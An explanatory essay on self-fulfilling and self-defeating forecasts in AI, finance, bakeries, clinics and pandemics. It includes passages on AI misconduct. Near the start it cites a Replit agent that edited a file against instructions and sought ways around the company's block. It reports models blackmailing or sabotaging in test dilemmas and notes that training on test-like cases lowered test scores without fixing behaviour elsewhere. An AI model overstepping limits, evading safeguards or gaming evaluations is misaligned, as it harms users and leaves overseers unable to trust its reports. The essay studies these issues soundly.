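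In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project considers whether scenarios like its own could make AI worse, and argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining text. The team points out that Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, despite all the films about killer robots. They expect misalignment to come mainly from training that rewards success at difficult tasks, because it can teach a model to treat rules as obstacles. They cite an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after being told not to, then looked for ways around the block the company had put in place.

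The team also calls a single scenario "a drop in the ocean". A scenario of 50,000 tokens would be less than a ten-millionth of the text in Tice and colleagues' experiment, where raising the misaligned choices by 6 points took about 100,000 times as much text as one such scenario. Articles and arguments about a famous scenario add more text, but nowhere near 100,000 times as much. If the effect turned out to matter, companies could remove such text from their training data, which would be far easier than persuading people to stop writing about the risk.

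The sceptics are probably right about ordinary use, where post-training covers most of what a model has to do. Unfamiliar situations are still a worry, because Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining matters most where post-training has left a gap. A model that has gained unusual power might well face such a situation. Turner told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical". The experiments so far support his view, and give more reason to add good examples than to fear bad ones.

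### Tests that decide releases

Companies also forecast risk when they test a model before releasing it. A company that releases only models with good test scores is relying on those scores to predict how the models will behave with real users. The scores can predict this less well once the company starts training models to do well on the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of invented dilemmas similar to those in their tests, which included opportunities for blackmail and sabotage. The best version of this training cut the rate of misconduct in the tests from 22% to about 3%, and a larger set of examples cut it to about 1%. Yet this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that used different situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar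 situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained this way.

Suppose models have always misbehaved ten times as often in a company's test as with real users. A new model misbehaves in 20% of test cases, so the company expects a rate of 2% in use. It trains the model on similar cases, and the test rate falls to 1%. Anyone who relies on the old ratio will now expect a rate of 0.1% in use, but if the training changed little about how the model behaves outside the test, the true rate might still be 1.8%. This is counterperformativity, since using the test to guide training has made it a worse predictor of behavior in use. Credit ratings became less accurate in a similar way when firms searched for the riskiest loans that would still earn a good grade.

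The company can avoid this by keeping the test out of training and teaching good behaviour another way. Kutasov and colleagues got about the same improvement in the tests from a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas. Those conversations looked nothing like the tests, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

Models may also come to recognise a test. OpenAI's researchers warn that training on documents about AI misbehaviour could make a model better at noticing tests without making it behave better elsewhere. Publishing a test adds to this problem because its description can end up in the next model's pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it. Developers can't assume the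 same of models pretrained since.

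## Forecasts made by AI systems

An institution that gets its forecasts from an AI system may be in a weaker position than a trader who used Black's option sheets. The sheets came out monthly on paper, and a trader who distrusted them could buy a rival's figures or do without. Many others may consult the same AI system, software may act on its forecasts before anyone reads them, and the next version may be trained on results that the current version's forecasts helped to produce.

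When many people rely on the same forecaster, their mistakes don't cancel out the way independent mistakes tend to. Suppose 100 pension funds each buy or sell $10 million of shares a month, depending on a forecast. If every fund makes its own forecast and is as likely to buy as to sell, most of the purchases and sales offset each other, and the difference between them is typically about $100 million. If all 100 use one system and get the same answer, they trade $1 billion in the same direction. Even if only 20 funds use it, their $200 million is more than twice the typical imbalance among the other 80.

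Software that acts on its own forecasts can distort the data it later learns from. Suppose a bakery's customers want 100 loaves on half of all days and 140 on the other half. The bakery's software forecasts how many loaves the shop will sell and orders that number. It starts with 120, the true average demand. The shop then sells 100 loaves on quiet days and runs out at 120 on busy ones, so recorded sales average 110. As the software retrains on these records, its forecast drops to 110, then 105, and eventually settles at 100. By then the forecast is right every day, but on busy days the shop turns away customers for 40 loaves, and the sales records don't show this unmet demand.

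De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that such loops are a normal part of using machine learning in public services. In one of their examples, a system helps a clinic keep HIV patients in care. Clinic staff contact patients because of the system's predictions, and the next model is trained on what those patients then do.

When people act on an AI system's forecast, the results can mislead a later model trained on them. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would drop out of care, but only 10% would if a nurse phoned them. The first model forecasts 40%, the nurses phone, and 10% drop out. A second model trained on those records forecasts 10%, so the nurses phone other patients instead, and 40% of the group drop out. The clinic can avoid this by recording who got a call and including that in the training data.

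### An AI that predicted nothing

A forecast can also change people's behaviour before they know its content. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four studies with 1,305 people. In the main task, each participant could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants knew that the prediction was already final, but not what it was.

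Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. But someone who thinks the AI is good at predicting choices may reason that people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it. Philosophers call this Newcomb's problem. The experiment had no real predictor, because the researchers had fixed the "predictions" in advance.

In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in the box. In the second, the figures were 42–45% and 15%, and chatting with an AI system beforehand made no difference. Taking only Box B costs a quarter of the possible winnings if the box is full and all of them if it is empty, so on average the participants lost between 10.7% and 42.9% of what they could have earned.

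Naito and Shirado think that many participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had already predicted, but this is probably only part of the explanation. On average, participants in the second study guessed that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, someone reasoning this way would expect $1.86 from taking only Box B and $2.14 from taking both. Giving up the guaranteed dollar makes sense only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Some participants also wrote that they were trying to outwit the AI by doing the opposite of what it would predict.

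Predictions by human experts have this effect too. In the third study, participants imagined situations such as deciding whether to attend a second company's interview when the first company had already predicted whether they would. The share who gave up the extra option was 10.6% with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction.

The fourth study ran the box task for five rounds with 201 people, who saw the AI's prediction and their winnings after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half it always predicted both boxes. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because more people in the second group began taking both boxes. By the last round, only 30.6% of that group still took Box B alone.

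Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Because the prediction was that participants would take both boxes, Box B was empty in every round for this group. Anyone who took it alone got nothing and soon had a good reason to take both, which made the prediction come true. Nobody played five rounds against a random wheel, so some of the change may have come from practice.

The study is also a rare test of the premise that people read a match as accuracy and come to rely on the forecast more. Participants did not do this, and their estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout. Naito and Shirado suggest that observers who looked only at the results might still conclude that the AI had improved. The experiment had no such observers, but the suggestion is plausible, since a manager reading the overall figures would see accuracy rise by more than eight points,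 while each participant saw only five results of their own.

### Who is responsible

The bakery's loop can grow without anyone's trust, because the software retrains itself whatever the baker thinks of it. King and Mertens distinguish two kinds of loop for this reason. In a credibility loop, apparent successes lead people to rely more on a source of predictions. In an outcome loop, the results of earlier predictions become the data for later ones. Either kind of loop can make an error permanent, so evidence that users remain sceptical, as in the box experiment, is only partly reassuring.

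King and Mertens add that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a self-fulfilling prediction, because such predictions hide their own mistakes. A credit-scoring company treats a borrower's risk as a fact about the borrower, and a bank treats the score as a fact when it sets the interest rate. If the borrower defaults because of the higher rate, the company can say it only made a prediction, and the bank can say it only acted on one. King and Mertens call the underlying error a process mistake, which means treating something as beyond one's influence when it isn't.

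They think the usual way of organising data science makes such mistakes more likely, and quote *Harvard Business Review* advice to keep statisticians separate from the managers who use their results. A general-purpose AI system separates them further, because the company that built it may not know that a bank is using it to judge borrowers.

People can know that a forecast helps cause the outcome it predicts and still treat that outcome as evidence that the forecast was right. Doctors who withdraw life support after a poor prognosis know that the patient will die, yet King and Mertens warn that an unbroken run of such deaths may still make them more confident in the test.

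De Unánue and Sobrino are less troubled by predictions that change their targets. Some systems are meant to do this, such as those that warn police supervisors which officers are at risk of misconduct. They propose judging a system by its effects, compared with what the organisation did before. The bakery's software would fail this test if the baker used to sell more bread by guesswork, no matter how accurate the software's forecasts had become. The test requires somebody to remember or record how things worked before the software arrived, which gets harder the longer an institution relies on it.

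### A machine rewarded only for accuracy

In October 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski published a story on LessWrong, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine built only to make accurate predictions. If it predicts that share prices will rise, investors buy and prices do rise. The machine may therefore become more accurate by making predictions that cause themselves to come true, even if nobody designed it to control people.

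In the bakery, a forecast of 100 loaves is always right, but so is a forecast of 50 or zero, because the shop can't sell bread it hasn't ordered. Suppose the bakery chain tries two versions of the software in similar shops. One always forecasts 120 loaves, sells an average of 110, and is wrong by 20 on half of all days. The other always forecasts 90, sells 90, and is never wrong. A manager who keeps the more accurate version will sell less bread. The manager's choice alone favours self-confirming forecasts, even though neither version has any information about the effects of its forecasts.

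Whether training favours self-confirming forecasts in the same way depends on how developers train the system. If they train it only on old records, its predictions can't change those records, so it gains nothing by learning to influence people. If they score each prediction by what happens after the system announces it, and strengthen whatever scored well, the system can score better by influencing people. Many systems fall in between, because companies train them on old records, put them to use and then retrain them on the new records. Such a system can drift towards self-confirming forecasts, as the bakery's did, even if its training never directly rewarded influence.

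An AI system doesn't need a concept of itself to make self-fulfilling predictions. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John Maxwell points out that two systems without one could lead each other towards self-confirming predictions if each could see what the other predicted. Suppose two banks use different AI systems to estimate the chance that a company will default. The first system raises its estimate after a bad month. The second treats the higher estimate as new evidence and raises its own, and the first then does the same. Both banks charge the company more to borrow, which makes default more likely. Using different systems therefore doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts if each system learns from the other's output.

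### Oracles and central banks

Institutions followed famous forecasters long before AI. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) considers what happens when investors trust one person's judgement as much as many trust Warren Buffett's, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. If Buffett buys a share at $30, he and his imitators may push the price to $33. Levmore thinks it can still be sensible to buy at $33, because Buffett probably expected a rise of more than 10%. The purchases have then produced part of the rise he expected, but the price will fall back if the company's earnings don't justify it.

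A pessimistic forecast can raise returns instead of lowering them. Levmore's example is private equity, in which firms raise money to buy companies whose shares don't trade on public markets. Suppose the firms have ten possible investments, with returns of 12%, 11%, 10% and so on down to 3%. If they have enough money for all ten, the average return is 7.5%. If Buffett says that private equity is a poor investment and half the money leaves, the firms keep the best five, and the average rises to 10%. Buffett's forecast lowers the price of existing stakes in private equity but raises the return on new investments, so it proves wrong only if he was forecasting the return on new investments. Levmore doubts that anyone could isolate this effect in real data, because too much else changes at the same time. He also expects it to fade as investors learn the pattern.

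Investors can learn the pattern because Buffett's purchases are well known. But someone who asks an AI system which shares to buy gets a private answer and can't tell how many other people have just received the same one. Buffett also puts his own money into what he recommends, whereas an AI system loses nothing when its users do. These differences make it harder for investors to account for others acting on the same advice, so they are more likely to mistake a price rise for independent confirmation that the advice was right.

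Beretta, Dianova and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based forecasting and market expectations*, raise a similar worry about central banks. They offer a conceptual model of how widely available AI could make economic expectations self-fulfilling, urge central banks to prioritize the problem, and discuss eight possible strategies for them. Expectations matter to a central bank because it sets only a short-term interest rate, while mortgage rates depend largely on where lenders think that rate will go.

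It isn't obvious whether an AI forecast of a central bank's decision would make that decision more or less likely. If a popular AI system forecasts that the bank will cut its rate next month, lenders might make mortgages cheaper at once. The bank might then cut its rate to avoid the shock that disappointing the markets could cause, or it might decide that cheaper mortgages have already helped the economy enough and leave the rate alone. A central bank is in a better position than a borrower with a low credit score, since it can see the forecast, explain its plans and choose its response. The argument of Beretta and colleagues gives it a reason to watch whether people's expectations are becoming more alike, which would be the first measurable sign of the problem.

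### Shared models in finance

Warnings about AI and financial stability often concern firms acting together because they rely on the same or similar models. Fair Observer's *When AI Confuses the Central Banker* (2026) calls this "model monoculture" and lists it among the ideas that monetary policy now needs. Vilorio de Painter, in *Rethinking policy transmission in the age of AI*, argues that managing "machine expectations" may require new forms of oversight. Both are arguments about what could happen, not evidence that AI systems have yet caused market participants to move together.

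The best evidence that a shared rule can deepen a fall in prices still comes from 1987, when portfolio insurers sold according to formulas far simpler than any modern AI system. Researchers have observed smaller effects with newer software. Economists have found, for instance, that companies expecting computers to read their financial reports avoid words that the software counts as negative. This makes the software's readings less reliable, much as lenders' gaming made credit ratings less reliable, but it doesn't endanger the whole market.

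If regulators knew which AI supplier each firm used, they could test whether firms with the same supplier trade in the same direction more often than similar firms with different suppliers, especially just after a supplier releases a new version. If only that supplier's customers suddenly changed how they traded, the change would be hard to explain by anything other than the new version.

AI could also help regulators foresee trouble. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025) use machine learning to forecast stress in financial markets, a goal they describe as long elusive. Even a good forecast would be difficult to publish, though, because an official warning could cause the predicted trouble, as in the charging-point market.

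Investors who use the same AI system will probably act less uniformly than the warnings suggest. Firms give the system different data and instructions, and a pension fund that needs money in thirty years may buy on the same forecast that leads a day trader to sell. A firm also has little to gain by trading on a forecast that its rivals already have, because their trades will have moved the price. Investors therefore have a reason to look for information that the popular system lacks.

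Traders with better forecasts can profit by betting against an AI system's mistakes, as they could have done with a faulty option formula. If the system's users sell a company's shares too cheaply, a fund with a better forecast can buy them, which pushes the price back up.

Such opportunities don't remove every shared error quickly. The NBER paper *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* describes a machine-learning system that economists trained on data from 1970 to 2005. They then used it to make forecasts up to 2023, giving it only the information available to investors at each date. The paper found that investors made predictable mistakes in forecasting earnings and share returns, which the system avoided by continually learning from new data. Such a system could correct the consensus if only some investors used it, but its own mistakes would become the consensus if nearly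 all of them did.

Betting against an error works much less well when the error changes the outcome. Suppose every bank uses a system that wrongly predicts that a sound company will default, and they all refuse to renew its loans. The company runs out of cash and defaults. A fund that correctly judged the business sound and bought its shares loses its money. To profit, the fund would have to lend the company everything it needed. Similarly, strong American banks survived runs when others lent to them or bought new shares in them.

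Lending, insurance and hiring are more exposed to shared errors than stock trading is. If a model's mistake leads every bank to refuse a borrower, the borrower never gets the chance to repay, so the banks have no repayment records that could reveal the mistake. A new lender could make money by lending to people the others had wrongly refused, but only if it had different data to identify them. If it bought its scores from the same supplier, it would refuse them too.

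## How to forecast when people will act on the forecast

A bank that asks for a borrower's chance of default usually gets one number, but that chance depends partly on the interest rate the bank then charges. The bank could instead ask for a conditional forecast for each of two rates it might charge, and use the forecasts to choose between them.

### One forecast for each option

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows how this helps in a pandemic. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever forecasters put the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, and that cases always stay low with distancing and soar without it. As with the town and its levee, no single forecast is right, but the forecasters can publish two, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. The government then chooses distancing, and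 both forecasts are correct, although only the second is tested.

The pair works only if the forecast affects cases through the government's decision alone. If the first forecast frightens people into staying at home whatever the government does, cases will stay low without a distancing policy and that forecast will be wrong. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) identifies this weakness in *Report 9*, the projections that Imperial College London published in March 2020. Those projections depended on government policy but ignored people who changed their behaviour without being told to. A single policy can also allow very different behaviour. Under a German rule that let a household meet one other person, someone could see the same friend every time or a different friend every night, and a frightening forecast could affect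 which they chose.

The decision and the outcome must also share no hidden cause. Governments tend to impose distancing when an outbreak is already bad, so past records may show more cases with distancing than without it. A forecaster who copied that pattern would make distancing look harmful.

When forecasters can't meet these conditions, they can forecast a shorter period. Some Covid-19 forecasts covered a period too short for new public health measures to have much effect. This helps little with AI, because the most important forecasts cover years in which governments and companies can react.

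Climate scientists have long used conditional forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, publishes a separate temperature forecast for each of several pollution scenarios. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends the same approach for AI, partly because it shows decision-makers how much their actions could matter. A government can't judge whether a licensing law is worth passing from a single 20% forecast of a serious AI accident, but it can from forecasts of 30% without the law and 15% with it.

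### Forecasters who steer the decision

Conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new way to influence events. Suppose a minister must choose between two training schemes for unemployed people, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. The minister pays a forecaster for accuracy, measured by the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the forecaster is honest, the minister picks the first scheme and the expected error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first scheme a 20% chance, the minister picks the second, and the expected error falls to about 0.19 because the second scheme's result is easier to predict. The lie isn't discovered because the minister never tries the first scheme.

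Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. With one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the decision-maker always gets the option she prefers. The minister could pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen scheme works, but she would have to put a value on every possible result in advance. She could sometimes choose a scheme at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but she would sometimes have to run a scheme she expected to fail.

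If the minister makes many similar decisions, she can compare each forecast with how often the chosen schemes succeed, and ignore the error that comes from chance. Honest forecasts of 50% and 25% would then score equally well, so the forecaster would gain nothing by steering her towards the second scheme. This method needs at least two results for each option she chooses, so it can't score a forecast of a single event.

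*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each on their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of their rivals. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the minister towards an outcome that is easier to predict, because their rivals can predict it more easily too.

Suppose the minister has two forecasters, uses the more optimistic forecast for each scheme, and picks the scheme that then looks best. If both forecasters give the first scheme a 20% chance, she picks the second and they tie. Either of them can do better by giving the first scheme its true chance of 50%. She then picks that scheme, and the honest forecaster has an expected error of 0.25 against the other's 0.34. A forecaster who exaggerates also does worse than an honest rival. If one forecaster gives the second scheme a 60% chance, the minister picks it, and that forecaster's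 expected error is 0.31 against the rival's 0.19.

Hudson's proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the minister keeps to her rule even when the forecasts conflict. It also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, which would not be true of someone selling the second scheme. The rule gives forecasters only a weak reason to be honest about options the minister doesn't take. She must also describe her options in enough detail, or a forecast may change how she carries them out. In Hudson's example, a professor is choosing a restaurant for lunch. If a forecaster predicts a disappointing meal at one restaurant, the professor may order something cheap there, and the meal may disappoint for that reason.

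Hudson tested the idea by training AI models to predict outcomes for a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. Ordinary training, which rewarded the models for influencing the decision, made them better at predicting the results of the chosen action but worse at predicting those of the other actions. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both the models' accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Hudson calls this a toy environment, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for forecasts of real events.

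### Choosing a forecast for its effects

So far we have treated steering as a fault to remove, but some philosophers think that changing the outcome can be a legitimate aim. The dispute began with *Report 9*, which included a graph comparing the number of critical-care beds the epidemic would require with the much smaller number that British hospitals had. Britain drastically changed its strategy on the day the report came out and adopted almost all the recommended measures within days. The government's scientific advisers had previously offered ministers a range of options, but two days after discussing the report they recommended closing schools immediately.

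Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider the report's effect on advice and policy well documented, and its effect on individual behaviour more speculative. They argue that a model can succeed by changing the course of an epidemic as well as by predicting it, just as a doctor who warns a smoker about heart attacks may succeed by persuading the patient to quit. But they think these effects should be judged only afterwards, and they reject "wishful modelling", in which scientists build or choose a model for its effects.

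The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied in 2022 that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model" and that treating it as one would seriously threaten democratic decision-making. Social distancing has costs as well as benefits, and they think voters and politicians should decide whether it is worthwhile. A scientist who designs a model to encourage distancing has already made that decision for them, without an unbiased estimate of the costs and benefits.

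*Austinian model evaluation* (van Basshuysen, 2023) goes further than the 2021 paper and argues that changing the world can be a purpose of a model from the start. Economists, for example, use models to design rules for auctions, or for matching organ donors with patients, that will produce good results. Accuracy alone can't show whether such a model has achieved its purpose. Suppose modellers predict that 80% of people will get vaccinated if they are offered a small payment, the government offers it, and 80% get vaccinated. If the same number would have done so unpaid, the prediction was accurate but the model did nothing to raise vaccination.

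Van Basshuysen also argues that this purpose need not distort the estimates of costs and benefits. When a minister compares two policies, the forecasts have not yet changed anything, so they can describe both accurately. The estimates become biased only if scientists mislead people, for example by exaggerating the risk of a disease to get more people vaccinated. Van Basshuysen agrees with Winsberg and Harvard that this would be illegitimate.

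Organ matching is an imperfect comparison with a pandemic forecast. Patients who join a matching system know that someone designed its rules to produce a result, while people who read a forecast of deaths reasonably take it as a description of what will happen. But the answer to the charge of distortion is convincing, and it removes much of the disagreement because both sides reject slanted numbers.

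The choice is harder when several forecasts would be equally accurate. In the charging-point market that could collapse, forecasts of zero and of 9,300 would both come true, so accuracy gives the consultant no reason to publish one rather than the other. Ortmann (2025) argues in *Performative paternalism* that scientists sometimes can't avoid making such a choice for other people, and that it must then be possible to justify some choice. For example, scientists can model climate negotiations as a contest in which every country gains by polluting, or as a problem that countries can solve by cooperating. Ortmann and Walter Veit think that if each model would make itself come true, scientists should choose the cooperative one.

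Most people would probably agree about that example, but many choices leave some people worse off, and then Winsberg and Harvard's question of who should decide returns. In their later book, *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, they suggest that the public could help make the value judgements that go into models. The charging-point consultant could follow this advice by telling the council about both outcomes. If the council preferred 9,300, it could announce that number as a target, so people wouldn't mistake it for a neutral forecast.

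### Appraisal and mitigation

Machine-learning researchers now discuss the same choice using terms from Donal Khosrowi, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on *Report 9*. On the appraisal view, a model's influence can be one of its merits. On the mitigation view, modellers should predict how people will respond and adjust the forecast so that it is still right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports that Khosrowi found neither view satisfactory. The appraisal view may let modellers' values shape models in ways that make the models less credible, and the mitigation view may give up useful effects.

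Despite its name, mitigation can also have large effects. In the first charging-point example, the accurate forecast of 8,000 caused firms to build 4,000 points that would not otherwise have opened. *Performative Power in Science* (van Basshuysen) describes mitigation as controlling a forecast's effects rather than reducing them. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of machine-learning methods that minimise a model's error after people have responded to it. These methods keep the model accurate but don't account for how it changes the population. A forecaster who chooses mitigation still has to consider whether the change the forecast causes is a good one.

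### Practical safeguards

Five measures could make the sudden failure of a trusted forecast less likely or less harmful, and each weakens a different part of the argument that such failures can happen.

**Stating the response that a forecast assumes** makes it harder to mistake the forecast's influence for accuracy, but *Report 9* suggests that this helps only if readers notice the assumption. *Report 9* projected what would happen under several policies, yet critics called its model too pessimistic after comparing actual deaths with projections that assumed weaker measures than the government took. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think this scepticism may have contributed to the British government's reluctance to impose the short lockdown its advisers were calling for in autumn 2020. A fairer test would compare actual deaths with the projection for the policy the government adopted. AI forecasters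 could allow this kind of test by publishing a predicted date for each of several levels of spending.

Institutions could also **record who relies on a forecast**, to see how many users would have to change their plans at once if it failed. Official investigators added up the portfolio insurers' sales only after the 1987 crash. A similar estimate beforehand might have warned pension funds how many others planned to sell into the same falling market. Counting users isn't enough, because van Basshuysen argues that a forecast's power depends on how many people it reaches, whether they believe it, and whether it matters to what they do. A forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar has little effect if it reaches only people who would never buy any.

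**Keeping several independent models** weakens the pull towards any one forecast, because institutions that use different models won't all act the same way. But the models have to be able to fail for different reasons. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies tended to shrink when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians used the finding to justify spending cuts, and at least five other studies supported it. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and two colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in the original paper. Van Basshuysen thinks the other studies' agreement had probably made the faulty result more influential. Models can also agree for good reasons, as climate scientists do about global warming, so whether they share data and methods matters more than whether they reach the same answer.

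**Deciding some cases without the forecast** tests whether acting on it changes the outcome. Suppose a lender scores 12,000 borrowers a year as high risk and charges them a higher rate, except for 240 chosen at random, who get the ordinary rate. If 30% of those charged the higher rate default and only 18% of the 240 do, the higher rate is causing many of the defaults that the scores seemed to predict. The gap is about five times what chance would typically produce.

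The closest real examples are the classroom experiment on teachers' expectations, which found a modest effect, and Anthropic's separate audits, which showed that its blackmail test overstated a model's improvement.

Not acting on a forecast in some cases, in order to test it, can harm people. Some hospitals use models to forecast which patients will soon need to come back, so that staff can give them extra care after they leave. If the care works, the forecasts look wrong. A hospital could test the forecasts by withholding the extra care from some high-risk patients, but they might become ill again. If it has too few nurses to help every high-risk patient, it could choose who gets the care by lottery, which would test the forecasts without reducing the total amount of care. An employer that expects AI to replace clerks could test that forecast by continuing to hire normally in a few randomly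 chosen offices.

**Stress-testing commitments** can limit the damage if a forecast fails. The data-centre operator that forecast revenue of $100 million had $85 million of costs, so it could not cover them if revenue fell more than 15% short. If it had cut its fixed commitments from $60 million to $45 million, it could have survived a shortfall of 30%. But an operator that tests itself alone may assume that it can sell spare computing capacity to its competitors, who will have no money to spare for it if their forecasts fail too. Portfolio insurers made the same mistake when they assumed that someone would always buy the shares they needed to sell. A regulator or a large lender could avoid this mistake by testing all the operators against the same failure.

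The Options Clearing Corporation took a precaution of this kind when it switched to a more pessimistic model, though the effect on later crises is unknown. But if every operator is this cautious and signs smaller contracts, companies will build fewer data centres, and AI progress could fall short of a forecast of rapid progress that might otherwise have come true.
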